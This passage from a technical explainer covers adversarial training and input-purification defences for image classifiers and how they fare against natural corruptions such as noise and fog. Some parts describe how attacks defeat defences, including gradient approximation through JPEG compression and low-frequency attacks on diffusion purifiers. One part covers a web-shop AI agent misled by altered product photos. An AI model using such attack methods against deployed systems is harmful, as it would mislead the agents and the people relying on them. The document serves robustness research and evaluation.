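3. It runs the network on the attacked images and computes the loss against the original labels.
4. It updates the parameters to reduce that loss.

The program then attacks the next batch from scratch, because changes that caused errors with the old parameters may not cause errors with the new ones. A common budget for small photographs is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary image file.

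Generating the attacks takes most of the computation in adversarial training. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. Each attack step needs its own pair of passes, so ten attack steps and one parameter update take eleven pairs instead of one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of adversarially trained image classifiers, reports that adversarial training takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Using a single attack step would take much less, but the network may then learn to resist only that weak attack and still fail against one with more steps.

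TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits the loss into two parts:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean image $x$. The second is a penalty for giving different predictions on $x$ and its attacked version $x'$. Here $f$ returns a probability for each label, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

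$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Suppose a network gives a clean photograph a 90% probability of showing a cat and a 10% probability of showing a dog. If an attack changes these to 60% and 40%, the penalty is about 0.23. If it changes them to 10% and 90%, the penalty is about 1.76. The number $\beta$ sets how much consistency matters compared with accuracy on clean images. A related method, adversarial logit pairing, compares the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities.

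The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it is zero if the network gives the same wrong output for both images. Only the first part of the loss trains the network to give the right answer.

### Better in noise, worse in fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) give the clearest comparison by type of disturbance in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They trained the same network design in several ways and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 corruptions at five severities. One network had ordinary training, one trained on images with random Gaussian noise, one had adversarial training, and one used AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that a search program had selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations because the test includes those corruptions.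 The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the corruptions, averaged over the severities.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
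| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 85 | 81 |
| Snow | 85 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on all three kinds of noise in the test and on three kinds of blur. Accuracy fell by a point or less on motion and defocus blur, and it also fell on snow, brightness, elastic distortion, low contrast and fog. The largest loss was 17 points in fog, which the ordinary network had handled well. Losses can be larger when the corruption is severe. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result from Ford and colleagues in which adversarial training cut accuracy at the strongest contrast setting from 85.66% to 55.29%.

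In these results, average accuracy under corruption rose from 77% to 81%, but the mean corruption error, where lower is better, worsened from 100 to 108. This measure divides the network's error on each corruption by a baseline network's error, then averages the ratios. The baseline here is the ordinary network instead of AlexNet. On brightness, the error rose from about 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6, while on shot noise it fell from about 32% to 17%, a ratio of 0.5. Large relative losses on easy corruptions therefore outweighed the gains on hard ones. A safety engineer should look at the figures for each corruption and weight them by the conditions the system will meet.

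Suppose a camera produces only clean images and images with shot noise at the benchmark's average level. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points on the clean images and raises it by 15 on the noisy ones, so it reduces total errors only if more than about 38% of the images are noisy. Even then, training on random noise would be a better choice, because it gave higher accuracy than adversarial training on both kinds of image and needs no attack steps.

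AutoAugment beat ordinary training on 14 of the 15 corruptions and did slightly better on clean images. On this test it was the best of the four methods for accidental disturbances, although it wasn't designed as a defence against attackers.

### Why fog differs from noise

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns that get lighter and darker across the picture at different rates. Low-frequency waves change gradually and carry broad shapes and areas of colour, while high-frequency waves change over a few pixels and carry edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains.

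Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so compared with a photograph it has a lot of high-frequency content. Blur also acts mainly on high frequencies, because it removes fine detail. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies, because they change large areas together. To compare corruptions, Yin and colleagues measured the share of each one's energy that lies in the high frequencies:

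$$r(C) = \frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}.$$

Here $C(X)-X$ is the difference between the corrupted and the clean image, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Networks trained on attacks or on noise tended to gain accuracy on corruptions with a large share of high frequencies and lose it on those with a small share. Yin and colleagues concluded that both kinds of training make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which reduces the damage from noise but increases the damage from fog.

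One test added noise from a limited range of frequencies. With noise in the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the networks trained on attacks or noise. With high-frequency noise, the ordinary network did far worse than both.

Filtering images provided stronger evidence, because it changed which frequencies a network could use but involved no training on attacks. When Yin and colleagues removed high frequencies from every image before it reached the network, accuracy rose from 57% to 88% on glass blur and from 68% to 74% on shot noise, but fell from 90% to 82% in fog and from 82% to 69% in low contrast. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies instead raised accuracy from 57% to 65% in fog but lowered it from 45% to 40% in Gaussian noise.

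Frequency doesn't explain everything. Yin and colleagues also made artificial noise with the same average frequency content as fog and trained a network on it. The network became better at handling low-frequency waves but worse at handling fog. In the most severe fog, its accuracy fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of a photograph. Fog also has a structure that random noise with the same frequencies lacks.

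An engineer who knows which disturbance to expect can train on that disturbance directly. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained only on clean images were about 20% accurate under the strongest blur. Blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised that accuracy above 80%, though larger shares of strongly blurred images reduced accuracy on clean ones.

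Such gains may not extend to other disturbances. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Despite the title, the extra training used blur and noise, not attacks. Training on blur improved accuracy on blurred images, but training on either disturbance made almost no difference to accuracy on the other.

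### Networks that start with more knowledge

Many developers now take a network pretrained on a large image collection and train it further for their own task. The 2025 benchmark tests adversarial training in this setting. It combines 40 pretrained networks with the two losses described above and three training schedules, on six datasets of about 1,000 to 7,000 training images each. Five contain photographs of everyday objects, aircraft, flowers, pets or cars, and the sixth contains satellite images of land use.

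These combinations produced 1,440 classifiers. The researchers tested each on clean images, on attacks measured by three distances, and on common corruptions, for a total of 7,200 measurements. The attacks used in training had a max-norm budget of 4/255. The corruption test covered several kinds of noise and blur, snow, brightness, contrast and digital distortions, all at the middle severity, but not fog.

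The best classifier, a ConvNeXt trained with TRADES, averaged 66% across all datasets and tests. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, a design that scans an image with small filters. On the object photographs and the satellite images, the best classifiers scored above 80% on all five tests, including corruptions. A network can therefore handle both attacks and a mixture of corruptions reasonably well, at least on some tasks. These results required 50 passes through the training images, and with five the best average was only 26%.

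Accuracy on clean images was more closely related to accuracy on corrupted images than to accuracy under any attack. In general, classifiers that ranked highly on one test also ranked highly on the others. The average rank correlation was 0.795, where 1 means every test ranked the classifiers in the same order. It was 0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones, so a small network's resistance to attacks is a weaker predictor of how it will handle corruptions.

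Every classifier in the benchmark had adversarial training. Without an ordinarily trained network for comparison, we can't tell from the correlations whether training on attacks reduced errors on corrupted images. The correlations may only mean that better networks do better on everything. The corruption results are also combined into one score, which could hide gains on noisy images and losses on low-contrast ones.

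Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) made that comparison more recently in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, and adversarial training did badly. They tested a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories). The corruption figures below are averages over 15 types at all five severities.

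| Test images | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 86.8% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 86.1% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 68.5% | 52.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted | 51.8% | 28.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was less accurate on corrupted images mostly because it was less accurate on clean ones. Corruptions lowered accuracy by 9.5 points without adversarial training and 8.9 points with it, so the network's sensitivity to them hardly changed. On Tiny-ImageNet, corruptions lowered accuracy by slightly more points after adversarial training, even though accuracy on clean images was already much lower.

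In the 2019 results, by contrast, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77% to 81%. Pretraining probably explains part of the difference. The pretrained transformer already classified 86.8% of the corrupted images correctly, so adversarial training had fewer errors to remove. But the two experiments also used different network designs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

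Adversarial training made the transformer harder to attack. A 20-step attack on clean CIFAR-10 images reduced its accuracy to zero without adversarial training and to 43.6% with it. On images corrupted at the highest severity, the attack again reduced the original network's accuracy to zero, while the adversarially trained network kept 25.2%. Without an attack, however, the original network was more accurate on the same kinds of corrupted images, at 77.0% against 69.6%. That loss of accuracy might be justified in a system that faces attackers, but not in one that faces only ordinary disturbances such as bad weather.

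Wang, Ding and Wang also tried changing only the roughly 5% of parameters where attacks produced the largest gradients. The network resisted attacks about as well as it did with full adversarial training. Its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 74.0%, slightly lower than with full training, so leaving most parameters unchanged did not preserve the network's original ability to handle corruptions.

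Both studies used networks with fewer than 100 million parameters, which are small compared with the largest current vision systems. They also tested only classification, whereas a car's vision system has to find each object and judge its position. The 2025 benchmark left out object detection mainly because adversarial training takes so much computation.

### Does the network have to lose accuracy on clean images?

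The most consistent drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean images. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, trained a smaller network from scratch on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 94.4% with ordinary training, 83.8% with adversarial training and 81.4% with TRADES. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, the figures were 0%, 48.2% and 49.0%. TRADES was slightly better than standard adversarial training against attacks but worse on corrupted images, at 73.8% compared with 76.2%. A defence's ranking against attacks therefore does not reliably predict its ranking against ordinary disturbances.

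Part of the loss may come from the network relying less on fine detail. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes that training methods that make a network ignore high-frequency features also considerably reduce its accuracy on clean images. Those features are fragile, but they help to identify objects in undisturbed images.

Theory suggests that the loss of clean accuracy could be much smaller than it usually is. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) compared the best possible ordinary classifier with the best possible classifier under attack, in a simplified mathematical setting. For small max-norm budgets, the gap in clean accuracy grew in proportion to $\epsilon^2$ even in the worst case they considered, so halving the budget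 would cut the gap to about a quarter. They conclude that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in principle for small budgets, although practical training methods rarely come close.

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presents AdvProp, a method that uses attacks to raise accuracy. It relies on batch normalisation, a feature of many image networks. A normalisation layer takes the values that a unit produces across a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the values in a steady range. During training, the layer also stores running averages of these statistics for use on new images.

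Attacked images produce different statistics from clean ones. If both kinds pass through the same normalisation layers, the stored averages are a blend that fits neither. AdvProp therefore gives the network a main set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones, while all other weights are shared. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a later attempt to reduce the computation the method needs, describes the training procedure. The training program uses the auxiliary layers to create attacked versions of a batch of clean images. It then passes each kind of image through its own set of layers and updates the network on both. After training, developers discard the auxiliary layers, so the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

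AdvProp improved the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network of the time, by 0.7 points on clean ImageNet photographs and improved its ImageNet-C corruption score by 6.5 points. Larger networks gained more than smaller ones. A larger EfficientNet trained with AdvProp reached 85.5% on ImageNet without extra training data, better than a network with about 9.4 times as many parameters trained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs.

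These results show that training on attacked images can help a network recognise ordinary ones, and that the way the network processes the attacked images matters. They don't show that the finished network resists attackers, because Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp to improve recognition, and developers remove the layers that handled the attacks. The method also still requires a lot of computation. *Fast AdvProp* reports that AdvProp's accuracy dropped sharply when its training was shortened to use an ordinary amount of computation.

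Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues got a smaller improvement from a similar idea. Their method represents each category by a reference point inside the network. It adjusts these points using clean images but not attacked ones. It reached 84.6% accuracy on clean images and 76.7% on corrupted ones, slightly above standard adversarial training on both. On clean images, it was still almost ten points below ordinary training.

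### Birds and their backgrounds

Networks often learn spurious cues, which happen to accompany the right answer but don't determine it. A standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A network can score well by looking mainly at the background, but it fails on a waterbird in a forest. A driving network could make a similar mistake if nearly all the pedestrians in its training data were on pavements or crossings.

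Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features. This happened when the attacker's budget was measured by Euclidean distance or by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. With the max-norm distance, it happened only when the spurious feature had a larger scale than the real one.

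A linear classifier with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose the bird's shape and the background each contribute a value of 1 when they point to "waterbird". A classifier with a weight of 1 on shape and 0 on background gives a typical waterbird a score of 1, and so does a classifier with a weight of 0.5 on each. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of $\epsilon$ can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the weights, which is $\epsilon$ for the first classifier but only $0.71\epsilon$ for the second. Adversarial training therefore favours the classifier that also uses the background.

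With a max-norm budget, the attacker can lower the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same for both classifiers. But if the background contributes a value of 2, a weight of 0.5 on the background alone also gives a score of 1, and the attacker can lower it by only $0.5\epsilon$. Adversarial training then favours the background because its values vary on a larger scale. In each case, adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the cue that is hardest for a small attack to hide, whether or not that cue is the right one.

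Adversarial training can also have the opposite effect, as Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They studied linear classifiers on artificial data with one real feature and one spurious feature. They measured how easily each feature separates the two classes by

$$m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where the classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the values spread around those centres. A larger $m$ means that the classes overlap less. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to create attacked data, and trained a second classifier on those. They then compared the two on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the class.

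When the spurious feature was easier to separate and strongly correlated with the class, training on either Euclidean or max-norm attacks reduced accuracy. When the correlation was moderate, training on max-norm attacks improved accuracy across a wide range of settings. It also improved accuracy under a very strong correlation when the real feature was easier to separate. Training on Euclidean attacks did not consistently improve accuracy. Standard adversarial training, which generates new attacks at every step, gave the same pattern on the artificial data.

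These conditions are hard for an engineer to check. Wang, Pan and Wang used artificial data because it is hard to measure or adjust how separable the features in real photographs are. A more practical check is to test a network on images that break the expected link, such as pedestrians in unusual places, before and after adversarial training.

### From artificial corruptions to real photographs

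Most of the evidence above comes from corruptions that a program adds to existing pictures, and real changes in cameras, places and objects may affect networks differently. The 2025 benchmark cites two earlier studies that compared the two. Taori and colleagues (2020) found that robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated with robustness to natural distribution shifts, but Laugros and colleagues (2021) found a much stronger correlation when they used a broad range of artificial corruptions. These findings are compatible, because a few corruptions may represent only a small part of what changes in the real world. Adversarial training has mostly produced narrow improvements, and the findings suggest that an engineer should place little weight on an improvement against noise alone and more on an improvement across many unrelated disturbances.

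Adversarially trained networks still lose accuracy when the source of the photographs changes. The transformer that Wang, Ding and Wang trained was 85.0% accurate on the original CIFAR-10 test images, 72.8% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs in the same categories, and about 60% on ImageNet photographs of those categories. Without figures for the same network before adversarial training, these results don't show whether the training made the problem better or worse.

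AdvProp gives the most encouraging result on real photographs, improving accuracy by 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them. The gain is evidence that training on attacks can reduce some natural errors. But AdvProp trains on both clean and attacked images and keeps separate normalisation statistics for each, whereas standard adversarial training uses only attacked images.

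## Can a defence that attackers have beaten still prevent accidents?

Stronger attacks have beaten most defences, though not adversarial training, and security researchers have little use for a beaten defence. A safety engineer may still want one, because accidents depend on how often ordinary inputs cause errors, while an attack tests the worst input that a limited change can produce. Some beaten defences reduce errors on noisy inputs, but others only make errors harder for an attacker to find, which does not prevent accidents.

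### Adversarial logit pairing

In ordinary adversarial training, a network learns to give an image and its attacked version the same label, but it gets no signal that these two pictures are more alike than any other two with that label. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added such a signal. Their method compares the network's logits, the raw scores it computes for each label before turning them into probabilities, and penalises any difference between the two versions:

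$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|z(x_i)-z(x_i')\big\|^2.$$

Here $J$ is the adversarial training loss on a batch of $m$ images, $z(x_i)$ is the list of logits for a clean image, $z(x_i')$ is the list for its attacked version, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a photograph has logits of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and its attacked version has logits of 3 and 2. The network classifies both as "cat", but the penalty is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$.

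Kannan and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, against attackers who knew the network and wanted a particular wrong label. They reported 27.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time. The loss around each image was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so the attack needed more steps to find errors that were still there. The developers of the defence accepted the result for the network that Engstrom and colleagues had tested, but said that their own published figures came from other networks,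 which they had not released.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested logit pairing more broadly in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* and found a small benefit in some cases. They attacked a released network for Tiny ImageNet, which was 31.8% accurate against a ten-step attack but 3.6% accurate when the attack took 400 steps and started from 100 random points. They also trained their own networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Under the strongest attack, these were 13.5% accurate with logit pairing and 9.4% without it. When all the training images were attacked, pairing made almost no difference.

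### Steadier predictions, with large exceptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a publicly available Tiny ImageNet network with logit pairing on their ImageNet-P benchmark, in which images change slightly from frame to frame. Attackers had already beaten the defence, but on average it still made the label 41% less likely to flip between frames. The top-5 distance, which measures how much the network's five most likely labels change order, fell by 40%. The defence helped with noise, blur, weather and digital changes, and they described such broad improvement as rare.

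This evidence has two limits. First, both measures reward consistency, so a network that gives the same wrong label in every frame gets a perfect score. Logit pairing trains directly for consistency, but stable labels help a driving system only if they are also correct. Second, the released network that Mosbach and colleagues attacked had already been trained on the full ImageNet collection. It was 72.0% accurate on clean images, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary network they trained from scratch. If Hendrycks and Dietterich used the same release, some of the added stability may come from that earlier training.

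Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, measured accuracy instead. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with logit pairing and compared it with an ordinary network and with their own method, test-time training, in which the network also learns to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This side task needs no human labels, so the network can keep training on the images it receives in use and adapt to them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the highest severity of each corruption. The test-time training results are for the version that adapts continuously.

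| Test images | Ordinary | Logit pairing | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.1 | 83.5 | 91.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.5 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| Pixelation | 44.2 | 79.8 | 81.9 |
| JPEG compression | 70.2 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Snow | 74.4 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| Motion blur | 75.7 | 72.6 | 81.7 |
| Brightness | 86.5 | 78.3 | 88.8 |
| Fog | 71.9 | 35.2 | 83.1 |
| Contrast | 75.0 | 26.4 | 84.4 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 65.4 | 70.0 | 79.6 |

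Logit pairing raised accuracy by about 28 points in Gaussian noise and lowered it by about 37 in fog. It also nearly doubled the error rate on clean images. Its average advantage disappears in milder conditions. At the second of the five severities, the ordinary network averaged 81.2% accuracy and the one with logit pairing 80.3%. Adversarial training also produces gains in noise and losses in fog and low contrast, and Sun and colleagues expected this trade-off because logit pairing builds on adversarial training. Their experiment doesn't show how much the pairing penalty itself contributed.

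### How a defence can hide errors without removing them

A toy classifier shows how gradient masking works. It takes a single brightness value between 0 and 1 and outputs "sign" if the value is above 0.45. The input is a sign with brightness 0.48. An attacker computes the slope of the loss, finds that darkening the input increases the loss, and darkens it by 0.04, to 0.44, which produces a wrong output.

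Suppose a "defence" now rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before it reaches the classifier. The input 0.48 and every value close to it become 0.5, so a tiny change no longer affects the loss. The slope is zero, and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. But the input 0.44 becomes 0.4, and the classifier still gets it wrong. Rounding hasn't changed the classifier's answer to any input, apart from ties exactly on the boundary.

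Rounding doesn't protect against random noise, because the noise doesn't depend on slopes. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03, the input falls below 0.45 about 16% of the time, with or without rounding. An attacker can get around the rounding by trying many values or by computing the slopes as if the rounding step weren't there.

Logit pairing hid a model's errors less completely. The slopes remained, but the surface was bumpy, so they often led the attack to a small peak where it got stuck. Attacks with more steps and more starting points overcame this. Mosbach and colleagues found a more extreme case in logit squeezing, a method from the same 2018 paper that penalises large logits, takes less computation and needs no attacked images. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% with the usual attack settings to 5.0% when the attack used more and larger steps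 and 10,000 random starts.

### Noise as a test for false defences

Ford and colleagues used this difference to test several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already exposed as gradient masking. The defences included storing colours more coarsely, JPEG compression, denoising, and randomly resizing and padding the image. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which does make a network harder to attack, did improve it. Ford and colleagues concluded that the developers of the failed defences could have discovered the problem by measuring accuracy in noise, which is far easier than running a strong attack.

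The check can also reject a real defence, such as the attack-trained digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which did poorly in noise. A poor result in noise is therefore a reason to suspect masking, but proving it takes a stronger attack. The distinction matters less to a safety engineer, because a defence that doesn't help in noise is no use against sensor noise, whether or not it relies on masking.

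Logit pairing helped with ordinary disturbances even though attackers have beaten it, which is compatible with these findings. Ford and colleagues showed that defences which only hide gradients fail in noise, but a beaten defence may do more than hide gradients. The defences in their test altered the image before it reached the classifier, whereas logit pairing retrains the classifier to respond less to small changes. It hid some errors from weak attacks, but it also removed others. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, it would have passed the noise test easily.

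Accuracy in noise can improve greatly while accuracy under attack stays near zero, because the attacker is allowed to change the picture so much. A Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 numbers (64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each), so changing every one by 16/255 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 7. In the flat-boundary example from earlier, moving the nearest error out to a distance of 0.60 almost eliminated errors in noise, but an attacker who can move the picture by 7 will normally still reach that error.

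### Squeezing, compressing and denoising the input

Many defences clean the image and leave the classifier unchanged. Feature squeezing rounds each colour value to fewer levels, for example 8 instead of 256, so that small changes disappear. JPEG compression divides the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for fine detail. Denoising replaces each pixel with an average of similar ones.

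These methods work against an attacker who doesn't expect them. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested them on an AI agent that looks at a web shop page and picks one of five products. The attacker could visibly alter the photograph of one wrong product, by up to 64 of the 255 brightness levels. With JPEG compression, the agent picked the right product on 40.0% of pages when the attacker knew its model but not the defence, and on 8.3% when the attacker also knew about the compression. Adding random noise to the page did little better, with accuracy falling from 39.6% to 12.1%.

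To attack through JPEG compression, an attacker runs the real compression but computes the slopes as if it had left the image unchanged. One reason this works, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), is that simple filters and JPEG compression change an image so little that these slopes are nearly right.

Because these defences are mild, they are also of limited value against accidents. Coarser colours and JPEG compression did not help in the Gaussian noise test. A stronger filter, however, also affects images that don't need cleaning. Hendrycks and Dietterich put a denoiser in front of ResNet-50 and set its strength by an automatic estimate of the noise in each image. The mean corruption error rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the denoiser removed fine detail even from images without noise, and that this slight blurring increased errors on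 other corruptions by more than the denoiser reduced them on noisy images.

They had more success with contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation, a method from outside security that evens out the contrast in each part of an image. After they trained ResNet-50 further on images processed this way, its corruption error fell to 74.5%, and its error on clean images also fell slightly.

### Purification with diffusion models

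A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model to clean an image before classification. DiffPure first mixes the image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\eta$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta.$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The noise has to be strong enough to mask the attacker's pattern but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, which in theory produces a natural picture without the pattern, and the classifier labels that picture.

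Early tests made purification look very strong, partly because it is hard to attack. Computing exact gradients through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and the random noise gives a different output each time. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks were suitable. Using full gradients, they estimated the defence's accuracy under attack at about 47%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

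Later attacks lowered accuracy much further. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in the gradient code of earlier evaluations. They also objected to judging each attacked image by a single random purification, since an attacker can often submit the same image again. After they corrected both problems, accuracy fell below 17.19%. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some accuracy, but an attack with smooth, low-frequency patterns still brought it close to zero. *TARO* (2026) confirms this on CIFAR-10, where two standard purifiers scored 0.0% under the low-frequency attack, and proposes a newer purifier that is more robust.

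It is less clear whether purification has failed altogether. In the web shop test, an agent protected by a diffusion purifier was right on 87.5% of pages when attackers didn't know about the purifier and 57.5% when they did. A version with more noise raised the second figure to 80.8% but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points. Lin and colleagues treat the results under attack as upper limits, because a better attack could lower them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that approximate gradients can make purifiers look more robust than they are, and gives a way to compute exact gradients with much less memory.

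Much of the protection seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) considers an attacker who knows the random numbers the purifier will use, and concludes that purifiers evade attacks through randomness and can do little to remove the attacker's pattern. In the web shop test, one diffusion purifier left a median of 91% of the energy of low-frequency patterns in the altered photograph.

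Randomness stops an attacker from tailoring a pattern to the exact computation that will follow, but it gives no comparable protection against accidental causes of error such as fog, which isn't tailored to anything. Randomness can even add errors. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that a purifier may turn an image that the classifier gets right into one it gets wrong.

### Purifiers in noise and bad weather

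*SteeringTTA* (2025) directly tests DiffPure on accidental disturbances, using an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged within each family of corruptions.

| Corruptions | Without cleaning | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| Digital | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Noise | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Weather | 28.5 | 16.8 |
| All 15 types | 18.4 | 12.9 |

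DiffPure lowered accuracy on every family of corruptions, and in one of the four weather conditions accuracy fell from 21.4% to 1.6%. It did worse even on noisy images, which is surprising for a method that removes noise. This is probably because DiffPure adds a fixed amount of noise and then removes only that amount, so an image that was already noisy stays noisy. Its developers had warned about another weakness, that diffusion models are sensitive to colour and can't defend against colour-related corruptions. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) also found diffusion purifiers more sensitive to such corruptions than other purifiers.

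Purifiers are too slow for many uses. The faster one in the web shop test took 1.05 seconds to clean a page once on a data-centre processor, and the accuracy figures come from cleaning each page four times. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 0.03 seconds to clean each frame.

Researchers have redesigned diffusion cleaning to handle accidental image corruption. Diffusion-Driven Adaptation, from *Back to the Source* (2022), uses the same diffusion model as DiffPure but guides the denoising differently. *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) trains a model on pairs of clean and corrupted images with the instruction "Clean the image". Such a cleaner may not stop an attacker. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* left Diffusion-Driven Adaptation out of its corruption comparison because attacks defeat it. A defence that works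 against either accidents or attacks can therefore fail against the other, even when the methods being compared use the same diffusion model.

### A test before adopting a beaten defence

An engineer who is considering a beaten defence can test it in five steps:

1. Give the defence no credit against attackers. If the system faces any, something else has to stop them.
2. Compare the same network with and without the defence, using the same pretraining and training data.
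3. Measure accuracy in Gaussian noise. If it doesn't improve, the defence has probably only hidden gradients, and it needs strong evidence from another disturbance to stay in consideration.
4. Measure accuracy on clean images and on each disturbance the system will meet, at mild and severe levels, preferably with recordings from the real sensor. Stability between frames is a useful extra but can't replace accuracy. Then compute the expected change

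$$G = \sum_c p_c\,\big(A_c^{\text{defended}} - A_c^{\text{plain}}\big),$$

where $p_c$ is the share of inputs in condition $c$ and $A_c$ is the accuracy there. Reject the defence if $G$ is negative, or if accuracy in any one condition falls below the minimum the system needs.

5. Run the same comparison for a method designed for the expected disturbance, such as training on noisy images, and choose the better one that is fast enough.

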